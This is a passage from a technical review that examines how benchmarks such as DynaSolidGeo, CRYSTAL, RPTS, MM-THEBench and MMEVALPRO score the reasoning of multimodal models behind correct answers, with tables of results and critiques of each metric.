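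Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit that explanation better. It got 16 of the 35 counting questions right with one random seed, 11 with another and 5 with the last. In the sample questions, only the picture changes between seeds. Some of its 32 correct counts were therefore probably lucky or depended on a convenient viewpoint, but all 32 got full marks.

The word "causal" in the prompt and the score names overstates what the scores measure. S1 checks whether the reasoning agrees with and supports the answer, S2 adds a limited check of grounding against the text of the problem, and S3 checks for particular steps. None of them tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, so "Full Causality" means only that the reasoning fully supports the answer.

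### Results for 14 models

Wu and colleagues tested 19 models and report PA for 14 of them. The other five either produce no written reasoning or produce reasoning that customers can't see. They include OpenAI's GPT-5, which had the highest answer accuracy, 70.8%. Wu and colleagues revised the paper on 11 November 2025, so it covers no models released in 2026, and nobody seems to have published PA results for those.

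Wu and colleagues discuss the drop from AA to PA. The table gives the failure share, (AA − PA) / AA, calculated from their rounded figures. This is the share of a model's right answers whose reasoning fails. The table also gives each model's average output length when its answer was right.

| Model | Tokens per right answer | AA (%) | PA (%) | Drop (points) | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
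| DeepSeek-VL2 | 404 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 64% |
| InternVL3-78B | 562 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct | 756 | 22.6 | 16.6 | 6.0 | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B-Instruct | 762 | 22.1 | 16.3 | 5.8 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15,055 | 62.0 | 52.6 | 9.4 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 988 | 32.7 | 28.6 | 4.1 | 13% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 6,599 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 1.5 | 6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11,336 | 33.1 | 31.5 | 1.6 | 5% |
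| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4,866 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 1.7 | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | 10,236 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 7,515 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct | 6,046 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking | 10,954 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13,252 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The models rank quite differently by drop than by failure share. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest drop but the fifth-largest failure share, while DeepSeek-VL2 has the sixth-largest drop and the largest failure share. The drop equals AA multiplied by the failure share, so a model that rarely answers correctly cannot have a large drop. Even if every correct answer from DeepSeek-VL2 had failed, its drop would have been only 5.3 points.

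PA shows how many problems a model solves with acceptable written reasoning. The failure share is more useful for deciding how far to trust the reasoning behind a right answer, but it is less stable for weak models because they give fewer right answers. DeepSeek-VL2's 64% is based on about 80 right answers, compared with more than 900 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the figures contain copying errors. For Llama-3.2-90B, the overall results for the third random seed repeat those for the first, and the three batches average to a failure share of 24% instead of 27%. The batches for Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking don't match their overall results either. These discrepancies are too small to change the general findings.

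PA does seem to catch some guesses. Position questions ask, for example, which line through the vertices of a triangular prism is perpendicular to a given line. Six vertices define only 15 lines, so a blind guess would be right about 7% of the time. DeepSeek-VL2 got 10.7% of the position questions right, but only 1.7% with reasoning that passed. The reasoning check removed half of InternVL3-78B's right answers on these questions and about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On area questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely, it removed only 7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right answers.

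### Do thinking models reason more consistently?

Wu and colleagues observe that PA generally drops less for thinking models than for instruct models. They suggest that thinking models' reasoning is more coherent and more "causally consistent" with their answers. The study included no intervention, so its results could show at most that the reasoning supports the answers better, not that it causes them.

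Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, because it is a thinking model but has the largest drop. One possible reason is that the judge never read its actual trace. Google gives customers only summaries of its Gemini 2.5 models' reasoning, and Wu and colleagues don't specify what text they gave the judge. A summary leaves out steps, which could look like a jump to the conclusion and limit the score to 0.50. The averages are compatible with this, because they imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro's failing responses scored between 0.35 and 0.50 on average, so they were mostly incomplete rather than flatly contradictory. But Google also summarises the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 3% of that model's right answers failed, so summaries alone probably don't explain the difference.

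The cleanest comparisons are between the thinking and instruct versions of the same Qwen model. The failure share is 0.2% for the thinking version and 1.2% for the instruct version at 8B, and 0.3% and 1.6% at 30B. The thinking version does better at both sizes, but the differences are based on very few failures. About 20 of roughly 1,400 right answers from the two instruct models failed, compared with about five of nearly 1,900 from the two thinking models.

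Across all 14 models, response length separates high and low failure shares better than the thinking label does. The five models that average under 1,000 tokens per right answer all have failure shares of at least 12%. The nine that average more than 4,000 are all below 6%, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen's instruct models are among those nine, and their long responses may be why their failure shares are low.

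Part of the failure share may reflect how much a model writes down. Under the instructions, a model "may include reasoning steps before the final answer", and the example solves an equation in one sentence. A model that keeps its answer brief as a result could lose marks for skipped steps even if it reasoned well.

The judge, Qwen3-14B, comes from the same family as the five Qwen3-VL models, which have the five lowest failure shares. It may rate text that resembles its own more highly, or the Qwen3-VL models may write clearer solutions. A second judge from another family could help settle this, but Wu and colleagues used only one.

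The near-perfect scores are suspicious. In a smaller test, Wu and colleagues showed four Qwen3-VL models a rotating video of each figure instead of a still image. The two thinking models answered 35.0% and 47.3% of 503 questions correctly, and their PS was identical to their AA, so essentially all of their roughly 414 correct answers got full marks. It would be surprising if every trace were complete and free of contradictions, especially as the models did much worse with video than with images. The judge may have scored long, confident solutions too generously.

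Only human readers could establish how lenient the judge was. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their method and full human evaluation "has not been thoroughly examined", and they don't report how often the judge agreed with people. A failure share of 0.3% could therefore mean either that the reasoning is excellent or that the judge rarely flags errors.

### What the error counts mix together

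Wu and colleagues also sorted the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking by type. They counted 715 for Gemini and 525 for Qwen. Most of each model's errors were mistakes in visual perception or logic. They conclude that Gemini tends to reason badly from correct visual cues, while Qwen tends to misread the figure and then reason soundly.

An error here is any question that does not count towards PA, including those with a right answer but failed reasoning. Gemini answered about 573 questions wrongly, so roughly 142 of its 715 errors (20%) are right answers with failed reasoning. For Qwen, the share is only about 1%.

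This difference could explain some of the contrast between the two models. A judge that cannot see the figure will mostly fail right answers for faulty logic or missing steps, not for misreading the figure. Gemini's total includes many right answers that the judge failed, probably more often for logical errors, while Qwen's includes almost none. Comparing how the two models go wrong would first require separating the wrong answers from the right ones.

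### Joint and conditional rates

PA is a joint rate, the share of all questions on which the answer is right and the reasoning passes. The failure share is a conditional rate, calculated only over the right answers. Other researchers combine the same two judgements in other ways, sometimes under similar names.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VG-CoT*, had GPT-4o rate reasoning about photographs from 1 to 5 for its use of visual evidence, its coherence and its completeness. A rating of at least 4 counts as good. Their "faithful score" is the share of right answers among the responses with good reasoning, and their "consistency score" is the share of responses in which good reasoning goes with a right answer or poor reasoning with a wrong one. Writing C for a correct answer and G for good reasoning, the rates are

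$$\text{PA-style joint rate} = P(C \text{ and } G)$$

$$\text{failure share} = 1 - P(G \mid C)$$

$$\text{faithful score} = P(C \mid G)$$

$$\text{consistency score} = P(C \text{ and } G) + P(\text{not } C \text{ and not } G)$$

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with these results:

| | Good reasoning | Poor reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answer | 25 | 15 |

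Its joint rate is 40% and its failure share is 20/60, or 33%. Its faithful score is 40/65, or 62%, and its consistency score is 55%. The faithful score ignores the 20 right answers with poor reasoning, which PA was designed to expose. A model that reasoned well on only one question and got it right would have a faithful score of 100%, even if it guessed on all the others.

The faithful score uses the reasoning behind wrong answers, which DynaSolidGeo discards by scoring every wrong answer 0. DynaSolidGeo's results therefore can't show how often a model reasons well but still gets a wrong answer, for example by misreading a length and then making no further mistakes.

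The difference between the rates matters in the results of Lim and colleagues. They fine-tuned four models on reasoning that GPT-4o had written, with each step tied to a region of the image. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, answer accuracy rose from 58.2% to 63.2%, but the faithful score fell from 69.7% to 66.2%. That looks like a step backwards. The joint rate can be worked out from the published scores, if one assumes that all ratings are whole numbers, so that none falls between 3 and 4. The share of responses with good reasoning is then

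$$P(G) = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{consistency} - 1}{2 \times \text{faithful} - 1}$$

This gives 64% before fine-tuning and 89% after. Multiplying by the faithful score gives a joint rate of 44% before and 59% after, while the failure share falls from 24% to 7%. By PA, fine-tuning helped the model considerably. The faithful score fell because good ratings for wrong answers also became more common, rising from 19% to 30% of all responses.

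It is less certain that the reasoning improved, because GPT-4o wrote the training examples and then rated the models that had learned to imitate them. The ratings for visual evidence also measure how much a response uses the locations of objects and text, which isn't the same as whether those locations are right. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 79.8 out of 100 for visual evidence. When Lim and colleagues compared its predicted locations with automatically generated labels, its average precision was 48.7 out of 100 under a fairly lenient standard for overlap. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the locations were far from reliable.

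Joint rates similar to PA also exist outside geometry. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) evaluates AI agents that investigate medical records. Its "defect-free accuracy" counts a correct verdict only if the agent took none of the listed prohibited actions. The difference between ordinary and defect-free accuracy, called the "defect gap", corresponds to the drop from AA to PA. The judge has a log of the agent's actions as well as its final report, so it can check some claims about the process against the log.

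*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) in text-only mathematics failed on process, with a score of 3 or lower. This failure rate lies between those of the Qwen and Llama models in DynaSolidGeo, but the questions, scale and pass mark all differ. The meaning of "process score" also varies between papers. In *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), it is the fraction of required intermediate findings that an agent reports during a visual search. An agent can therefore score high despite a wrong final answer, whereas in DynaSolidGeo a wrong answer scores 0.

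### The same rule as a filter for training data

Researchers can also use a joint criterion to choose which traces a model learns from. In *MMVistaReason*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a small Qwen model had failed in all four attempts. For each question, they tried larger Qwen models in increasing order of size, generating four responses from each, until at least one response was acceptable. One of these larger models, Qwen3.5-27B, judged all the responses, including its own. An acceptable response had a correct final answer and no major reasoning error, such as a contradiction or an unsupported claim about the image. Small omissions and shortcuts did not disqualify a response. This produced about 528,000 traces.

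This test is much the same as PA and has the same weakness. The judge's instructions mention unsupported visual claims, but the prompt as printed has places only for the question, the reference answer and the response, not the image. Lin and colleagues don't report how many correct answers they discarded for bad reasoning, so the share of their candidates that failed is unknown.

One of the traces they print shows how lenient the filter can be. The question asks for the area of a shaded figure made of semicircles. The trace contains several incompatible descriptions of the figure, one of them left unfinished. It then uses a "standard interpretation for such figures (common in geometry problems)" and subtracts a semicircle of radius 2 from one of radius 6 to get 18π − 2π = 16π, or about 50.3, which matches an answer option. The arithmetic is correct and the answer agrees with the key, but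 the filter accepted the trace even though the model seems to have taken its interpretation of the figure from similar problems.

When several responses to a question passed, Lin and colleagues kept the one after which the larger model found the correct answer most probable. They measured this as

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question and image, $r$ is the trace and $a$ is the answer. Models trained on these traces scored slightly higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained on randomly chosen correct ones, by 0.29 points at the 4B size and 0.24 at the 9B size. The formula resembles a measure of dependence, but it contains no comparison with a different trace or with no trace at all. If the model would have given the answer anyway, any trace that doesn't put it off can get a high value.

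After this stage, Lin and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning on an outcome reward, which doesn't directly score the quality of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues also used an outcome reward when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on DynaSolidGeo. The training raised the model's answer accuracy from 17.0% to 26.0% on held-out questions. They report no PA for the trained model, so it's unclear how many of the additional right answers came with reasoning that supports them.

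## Scoring the steps: correct answers with missing or hallucinated steps

DynaSolidGeo's judge gives each response a single score, so a response that fails could contain one bad step or many. Other researchers score the steps one by one, usually by comparing them with a reference solution. This lets them look for missing steps and for hallucinated ones, meaning steps that nothing in the image, the question or general knowledge supports.

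### Matching steps to a reference list

*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) introduced CRYSTAL, a benchmark of 6,372 questions drawn from five older benchmarks. Almost half are competition mathematics and about a third are school science. Each question has reference steps, 11.6 on average. The tested model returns its own steps and then an answer. A sentence encoder, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, measures how similar each of the model's steps is to each reference step. Two steps can match if their similarity is at least 0.35, where identical sentences score 1. Each step can match only once.

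Suppose the model writes $p$ steps, the reference has $r$, and $m$ pairs match. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{p}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad \text{Match F1} = \frac{2m}{p + r}$$

Precision falls if the model writes steps that the reference lacks, and recall falls if it leaves out steps that the reference has. Match F1 combines the two.

One CRYSTAL question asks which way a dog in a photograph is moving. The six reference steps mention the person walking the dog, the direction of its head, the direction of its body, the motion blur, the leash and the conclusion that the dog is moving from left to right. Suppose a model writes only "The dog's head points right" and "It is travelling from left to right". If both match reference steps, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/6 and Match F1 is 0.5.

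The table gives results for five of the 20 models that Barrios and Jin tested. The last column is the share of matched steps that appear in the same order as in the reference.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Steps written | Precision | Recall | Match F1 | In order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 5.3 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 | 0.636 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 7.6 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 | 0.560 |
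| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 17.1 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.2% | 10.6 | 0.819 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.581 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.7% | 3.9 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.675 |

GPT-5 had the highest answer accuracy but only the eighth-highest Match F1. Its listed steps are also not its reasoning trace. The prompt tells models to analyse the image silently and not to reveal their internal reasoning, so a model that does hidden reasoning before it responds writes the list afterwards as a justification.

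### Bad reasoning or short answers?

Precision was higher than recall for 19 of the 20 models. Barrios and Jin call this "cherry-picking" and think it reveals a mismatch between models' training and transparent reasoning. But precision divided by recall is $r/p$, the number of reference steps divided by the number of steps the model writes. So on any question with a match, precision exceeds recall exactly when the model writes fewer steps than the reference. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also the only model that averages more than 11.6 steps.

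Each step can match only once, so a short list can't have high recall, however good it is. GPT-5 writes 5.3 steps on average, or 46% of the reference average, so it could hardly have scored above its 48% recall without writing more steps. Recall can be slightly higher than 46% because Barrios and Jin average it question by question.

The references are long partly because of how Barrios and Jin made them. They gave four open models the question, the image and the correct answer, and asked for evidence that justified the answer. Their published prompt for one of the source benchmarks includes the line "15-20 items is typical". A program then grouped similar steps from all four models and kept one from each group. A fifth model and a human annotator checked the result. The tested models didn't get the correct answer, and were told to include enough steps to make the answer evident "without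 filler".

Giving the answer to the models that write the reference steps makes those steps more likely to lead to the right conclusion. But it also tends to make the models list every detail in the image that fits the answer. For example, motion blur and the angle of a leash are reasonable evidence of a dog's direction, but someone who has seen which way its head and body point doesn't need them.

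Barrios and Jin reply that low recall reflects real omissions, because Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 0.765 and so the references can't be too complete for a model to match. That score shows that a longer list covers more of the reference, but the shorter lists may still include every step needed for their conclusions. The test for support is whether the answer still follows without the missing steps, and recall doesn't measure that. Low recall on CRYSTAL is therefore mostly evidence that the lists are short, though some of them may well have real gaps.

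High precision is also weak evidence of good reasoning. LLaVA-v1.6-7B got three quarters of the questions wrong, even though 96% of its steps matched the reference. Its steps may have been true but unhelpful, or the matching may be too lenient. A human annotator rejected 16 of 53 pairs that the encoder had accepted. Barrios and Jin had deliberately included many borderline pairs, so the usual error rate is probably lower. But a similarity score doesn't measure whether a step is true, so a wrong step such as "the last edge is 6" could match a reference step such as "the last edge is 5".

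### Steps in the wrong order

A second measure, Ordered Match F1, lowers the score if matched steps come in a different order from the reference. Let $L$ be the largest number of matched steps that one can read in the reference order by skipping the others. Then

$$\text{Ordered Match F1} = \text{Match F1} \times \left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{L}{m}\right)$$

For GPT-5-mini, $L/m$ averages 0.56, which brings its score down from 0.773 to 0.670.

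Barrios and Jin report that no model with a Match F1 above 0.66 kept more than 60% of its matched steps in order. Only GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.66. Qwen3-VL-8B, just below that threshold at 0.659, kept 62% in order. Weaker models often did better, but mainly because they matched only two or three steps, which are easy to keep in order.

Shuffling seven steps at random gives an average $L/m$ of about 0.50. GPT-5-mini matches roughly seven steps per question, so its 0.56 is only a little better than chance. It seems more likely that the reference order is often arbitrary than that one of the most accurate models in the test writes its steps almost at random. For example, it makes no difference whether a model mentions the dog's head before or after the leash. Order matters when one step uses the result of another, and Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their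 measure doesn't yet represent such dependencies.

### Rewarding matched steps

Barrios and Jin also used step matching in training. If developers simply add a bonus for good steps to an outcome reward, a model can collect the reward for the answer and ignore the bonus. Their Causal Process Reward makes the bonus depend on the answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.65 + 0.35\,F & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.3 \times 0.35\,F & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

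Here $F$ is a simpler version of Match F1 that counts shared words, because running the sentence encoder during training was slow and unstable. A correct answer earns 1.00 if its steps match perfectly and 0.65 if none match. A wrong answer with perfectly matching steps earns only about 0.11, so a correct guess still earns about six times as much as good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. The reward therefore penalizes bad reasoning much less than process-qualified accuracy does, which gives no credit for a correct answer with failing reasoning.

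The best version trained the model on answers alone and then added the step bonus, starting with questions that have short references. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer accuracy from 39.9% to 47.5% and its Match F1 from 0.480 to 0.633. It raised InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy from 37.6% to 45.8% and its Match F1 from 0.432 to 0.833.

InternVL3.5-4B went from 3.8 steps per question to 9.5 while its precision barely changed, so most of its gain in Match F1 came from writing longer lists of steps. The accuracy gains are hard to attribute to the step bonus. The Qwen model reached 44.3% with an answer-only reward, but only 41.4% with the step bonus and no preparatory stage. The answer-only run also broke down numerically halfway through, so it had less time to improve. Despite the reward's name, Barrios and Jin didn't test whether the trained models' answers depend on their steps.

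### Weighing steps in a tree

Some steps depend on others, but a list treats them all alike. *RPTS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) arranges the steps as a tree whose leaves are visual or textual evidence. Each step above the leaves draws a conclusion from evidence or earlier conclusions. GPT-4 rewrites the model's reasoning in this form, then scores the steps from 0 to 1. It is given only one step at a time so that the rest of the trace can't influence the score. For a conclusion read directly from the image, the score is its similarity to the annotated evidence. If any other kind of step scores below 0.5, GPT-4 scores it again with all the textual evidence and earlier conclusions as premises, in case the model cited the wrong ones. RPTS multiplies the new score by 0.8 and keeps either that or the original score, whichever is higher.

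The height $h$ of a step is the number of links on the longest path down to a leaf. Step $i$, with height $h_i$ and score $s_i$, gets the weight $w_i$, and the tree score is a weighted average:

$$w_i = \lambda^{|h_f - h_i|}, \qquad \mathrm{RPTS} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Steps at height $h_f$ get the most weight, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance from that height. Wang and Zang use $h_f = 1$, which emphasises the steps closest to the evidence, and $\lambda = 0.9$, which keeps every weight above 0.5 in trees up to seven levels high.

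For example, suppose that an image shows a box with edges of 3, 4 and 5 decimetres, and a text mentions a bag that contains 50 litres of sand. The model must agree or disagree that one bag fills the box. The box holds 60 litres, so it should disagree. A model misreads one edge as 6 and writes these steps:

| Step | Based on | Height | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edges are 3, 4 and 6 decimetres. | image | 1 | 1 | 0 |
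| The box holds 72 litres. | previous step | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One 50-litre bag does not fill it. | previous step and text | 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

$$\mathrm{RPTS} = \frac{1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 1}{1 + 0.9 + 0.81} = \frac{1.71}{2.71} \approx 0.63$$

The answer is right and the score is above Wang and Zang's threshold of 0.5, so they would not reject it. The two later steps are valid given what came before, and they raise the average enough to offset the misreading. In practice the misread step would probably score more than 0, since it resembles the correct one. With $\lambda = 0$, only the first step would count and the score would be 0. This kind of average is useful for locating an error, but it is a poor test of whether the whole argument holds, because one false premise can be enough to ruin it.

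Wang and Zang's benchmark has 390 short reasoning problems of this agree-or-disagree type, with 374 images. They tested mostly models from 2023 and 2024. In English, no longer counting correct answers with a tree score below 0.5 lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.84, and LLaVA-Next-7B's from 0.62 to 0.32. This excluded about 2% of GPT-4o's correct answers and nearly half of LLaVA-Next-7B's. Blind guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so a weak model is likely to get many answers right without good reasoning.

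The tree also shows where the reasoning went wrong. Every model scored lower on conclusions drawn from images than on those drawn from text. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.72 on images and 0.88 on text. But the settings affect how many answers fail. For InternVL2-26B, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1 with $h_f = 1$ reduced the share of questions with a correct but low-scoring answer from 18% to 10%, even though the traces were the same.

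### Hallucinations in long traces

CRYSTAL prompts models for a clean list of steps, but thinking models write long traces with false starts and rechecks. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) scored such traces on 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference steps, and human annotators corrected them. The reference lists are short, averaging 4.2 steps per question, because they include only the steps a solution needs.

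A text-only judge model, Qwen3-32B, divides a trace into steps. For each reference step, it then looks for the most similar step in the trace. To match, a step must have the same meaning and purpose as the reference step and be factually correct or logically consistent. Precision is the share of steps in the trace that match, and recall is the share of reference steps that the trace covers.

Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking had the highest answer accuracy on the image questions, 70.62%, but its step precision was 23.38% and its recall 58.34%. Correct steps that aren't in the reference also lower precision, such as checking a sum, ruling out another option or looking at the image again, so the low precision doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's steps were wrong. Its precision and recall suggest that its traces had about ten steps on average. Even if a trace of that length covered all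 four reference steps, its precision would be only around 40%.

The same benchmark also scores freedom from hallucination. For each question, the judge checks the trace against a list of requirements worth different numbers of points. If the trace fails one, the judge marks whether a hallucination caused the failure. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 94.1 out of 100, so its low precision was probably due much more to redundant steps than to false ones. However, the judge doesn't have access to the image and may miss a false description of something the reference doesn't mention.

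Huang and colleagues found hallucinations in fewer than 15% of the traces with correct answers and more than 30% of those with wrong ones. They conclude that perception hallucinations, such as misreading a position or a label, are the most common type. When Qwen3-VL-235B had a perception hallucination, 48.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 80.0% when it had a reasoning hallucination and about 29% overall. Across the eight models with such figures, the error rate was 49 to 65% with perception hallucinations and 65 to 85% with reasoning ones. These rates contradict the paper's claim that perception hallucinations "rarely lead to wrong answers".

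So misreading an image is less closely tied to a wrong answer than reasoning badly, but there is still a link. These figures don't show that the hallucinations caused the errors, since a difficult question can lead to both. Many answers were correct despite a misreading. Some of the misread details probably didn't matter, and in other cases the model may have reached its answer without relying on what it wrote about the image.

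A judge model with access to the image can check grounding without a reference solution. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) separate the steps that describe the image from those that reason about it, and have a multimodal judge compare each description with the image. Regenerating the descriptions that failed lowered the share of unfaithful descriptions while preserving answer accuracy. If correcting the descriptions doesn't improve the answers, the answers may not have depended much on them, though confirming this would take an intervention.

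### Several solutions to the same problem

Comparing steps with a single reference solution is unfair to a model that finds another valid route. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Seventy-two of them have at least two reference solutions, and a model gets the score for whichever one fits its steps best. On a problem about the angular momentum of two rotating masses, for example, GPT-5.4 with an image generator matched a solution that treats each mass separately, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched one that uses the inertia tensor. Both models got the right answer.

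The reference solutions interleave text with drawings, averaging 4.0 text steps and 3.3 image steps. The scoring combines two measures. For local alignment, a program pairs the model's text steps with the reference steps so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It may skip steps but can't change their order. Drawings get a separate score for how well they resemble the marked parts of the reference images. For global coverage, a judge model determines what fraction of the reference's key points appear anywhere in the response. With both measures between 0 and 100, the process score for reference solution $k$ is

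$$S_k = \sqrt{\frac{S_{\text{local},k}^2 + S_{\text{global},k}^2}{2}}, \qquad S = \max_k S_k$$

Process scores averaged higher for correct answers than for wrong ones: 42.9 versus 35.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.4 versus 68.8 for GPT-5.4 with its image generator, and 81.4 versus 64.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This is some evidence that the scores partly reflect how well a model worked. But easier problems could raise both accuracy and process scores, and a response that reaches the correct result will tend to cover more of the reference's key points.

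Process scores are harder to compare between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 38.3% of the text-answer problems correctly and had an overall process score of 38.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image answered only 15.6% correctly, yet even its wrong answers had an average process score of 64.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower because it writes only text and automatically gets 0 for every image step, so its score reflects its inability to draw more than its reasoning. Coverage of the text points is more informative for text-only models. On that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 87.3 for correct answers and 61.7 for wrong ones.

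### Asking separate questions instead

Researchers can also test whether a model has the knowledge that its answer seems to require, without reading its trace. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes 2,138 multiple-choice questions from three older benchmarks and adds two questions to each, written by annotators. One asks about something a person would need to see in the image to answer the original question, and the other about something they would need to know. "Genuine accuracy" is the share of these three-question sets in which the model answers every question correctly. The "consistency gap" is the model's accuracy on the original questions minus its genuine accuracy.

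GPT-4o correctly answered 55.2% of the original questions from MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, but only 15.4% of the triplets. Graduate students' accuracy fell from 92.1% to 86.1%.

Part of such a drop is inevitable, since getting three questions right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-4o's successes on the three types of question had been unrelated, it would have got about 17% of the triplets right, slightly more than it did. It correctly answered 57.3% of the perception questions, which ask what is in the image, and 53.6% of those paired with an original question it had got right. Solving the main problem apparently didn't make it more likely to answer the perception question correctly. The students scored around 95% on both measures.

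This suggests that GPT-4o often reached the main answer without what the annotators considered a prerequisite. It could have guessed, remembered the question or solved the problem another way. The method works even for models whose traces are hidden, and it needs no judge model. But it tests what a model can do when asked, which may differ from what it used on the original question. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o relies on the relation ∠BOC = 90° + ½∠BAC to solve the original problem, but fails to pick that relation from the options when asked about it separately. Failing a side question therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the idea or didn't use it.

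### Why the rates can't be averaged

The table shows why averaging these results wouldn't give a very meaningful estimate of how often models reason badly.

| Source | What the figure counts | Out of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrios and Jin, precision | Steps similar to a reference step | Steps written | GPT-5: 92.5% |
| *MM-THEBench*, precision | Steps that correctly restate a reference step | Steps written | GPT-5: 39.6% |
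| *MM-THEBench*, hallucination rate | Traces with a hallucination | Right answers | All plotted models: under 15% |
| Wang and Zang, loss of accuracy | Right answers with a tree score below 0.5 | All questions | GPT-4o: 2% |
| *MMEVALPRO*, consistency gap | Right answers with a failed side question | All triplets | GPT-4o on MathVista: 39.7% |
| DynaSolidGeo, failure share | Right answers with a process score below 0.75 | Right answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 15% |

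GPT-5's step precision is 92.5% on CRYSTAL and 39.6% on MM-THEBench. In both cases, researchers scored the steps in its visible reply because its trace is hidden. The questions and matching rules differ, but the number of reference steps also matters a great deal. CRYSTAL has about twelve per question, so almost any sensible step can match one, whereas MM-THEBench has about four, so most additional steps go unmatched. This difference also explains why precision is higher than recall on CRYSTAL and lower than recall on MM-THEBench.

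Rates per step and rates per trace also behave differently. Suppose that every trace has ten steps and that 5% of all steps are wrong. If the errors are concentrated in a few thoroughly bad traces, as few as 5% of traces contain an error. If no trace has more than one, 50% do. And if each step fails independently, the share is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A step error rate of 5% can therefore correspond to a trace error rate anywhere from 5% to 50%. Converting one to the other requires knowing how the errors are distributed across traces, which none of these benchmarks publishes in full.

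The denominators also differ. The loss of accuracy that Wang and Zang report is a share of all questions, while DynaSolidGeo's failure share is a share of correct answers only, so the two figures would differ even if the researchers agreed about every trace.

Researchers disagree about what makes a step bad. In *MM-THEBench*, a step must be correct to count as matched. *DRT* (2026), a paper on training models to write denser traces, instructs its judge to count a step as matched even if it contains a hallucination, and to record the hallucination separately. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which asks models to describe several differences between two images, is stricter about grounding. It reports that nearly 42% of GLM-4.5V's reasoning steps were not fully grounded, although the model scored 92.5% for detecting the differences. On *MM-THEBench*, the same model scored 92.8 out of 100 for freedom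 from hallucination. Some of this gap may come from differences in task difficulty, but steps that are "not fully grounded" are also much easier to find than hallucinations that make a trace fail a listed requirement, as *MM-THEBench* requires.

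## When the trace concludes one thing and the model answers another

Agreement is the easiest of the four properties to check because it only requires comparing the trace's conclusion with the answer. *Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of failure by VideoRFT, an open video model. Asked what a player in a video game sees on leaving a building, the model states in its trace that no smoke is visible, goes through the other options and chooses D, the player's teammates. It then answers C, smoke, which is correct.

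Under DynaSolidGeo's rubric, this response would score 0, but so would a response whose trace uses a wrong formula and reaches the same conclusion as its answer. Several groups have measured disagreement between trace and answer separately from other errors. They mostly find that training on outcome rewards makes it more common.

### Two tests

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested multiple-choice answers in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the trace and the final answer are consistent. In the second, the model answers again with the same trace and video but with the answer options shuffled. If the trace determines the answer, the model should pick the same option wherever it now appears.

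They ran both tests on a 7B Qwen model trained on example traces, then again after training it further on outcome rewards. Every benchmark except MathVista contains questions about videos.

| Test | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge finds trace and answer consistent | MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| Judge finds trace and answer consistent | MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Same option after shuffling | TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% |
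| Same option after shuffling | MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% |
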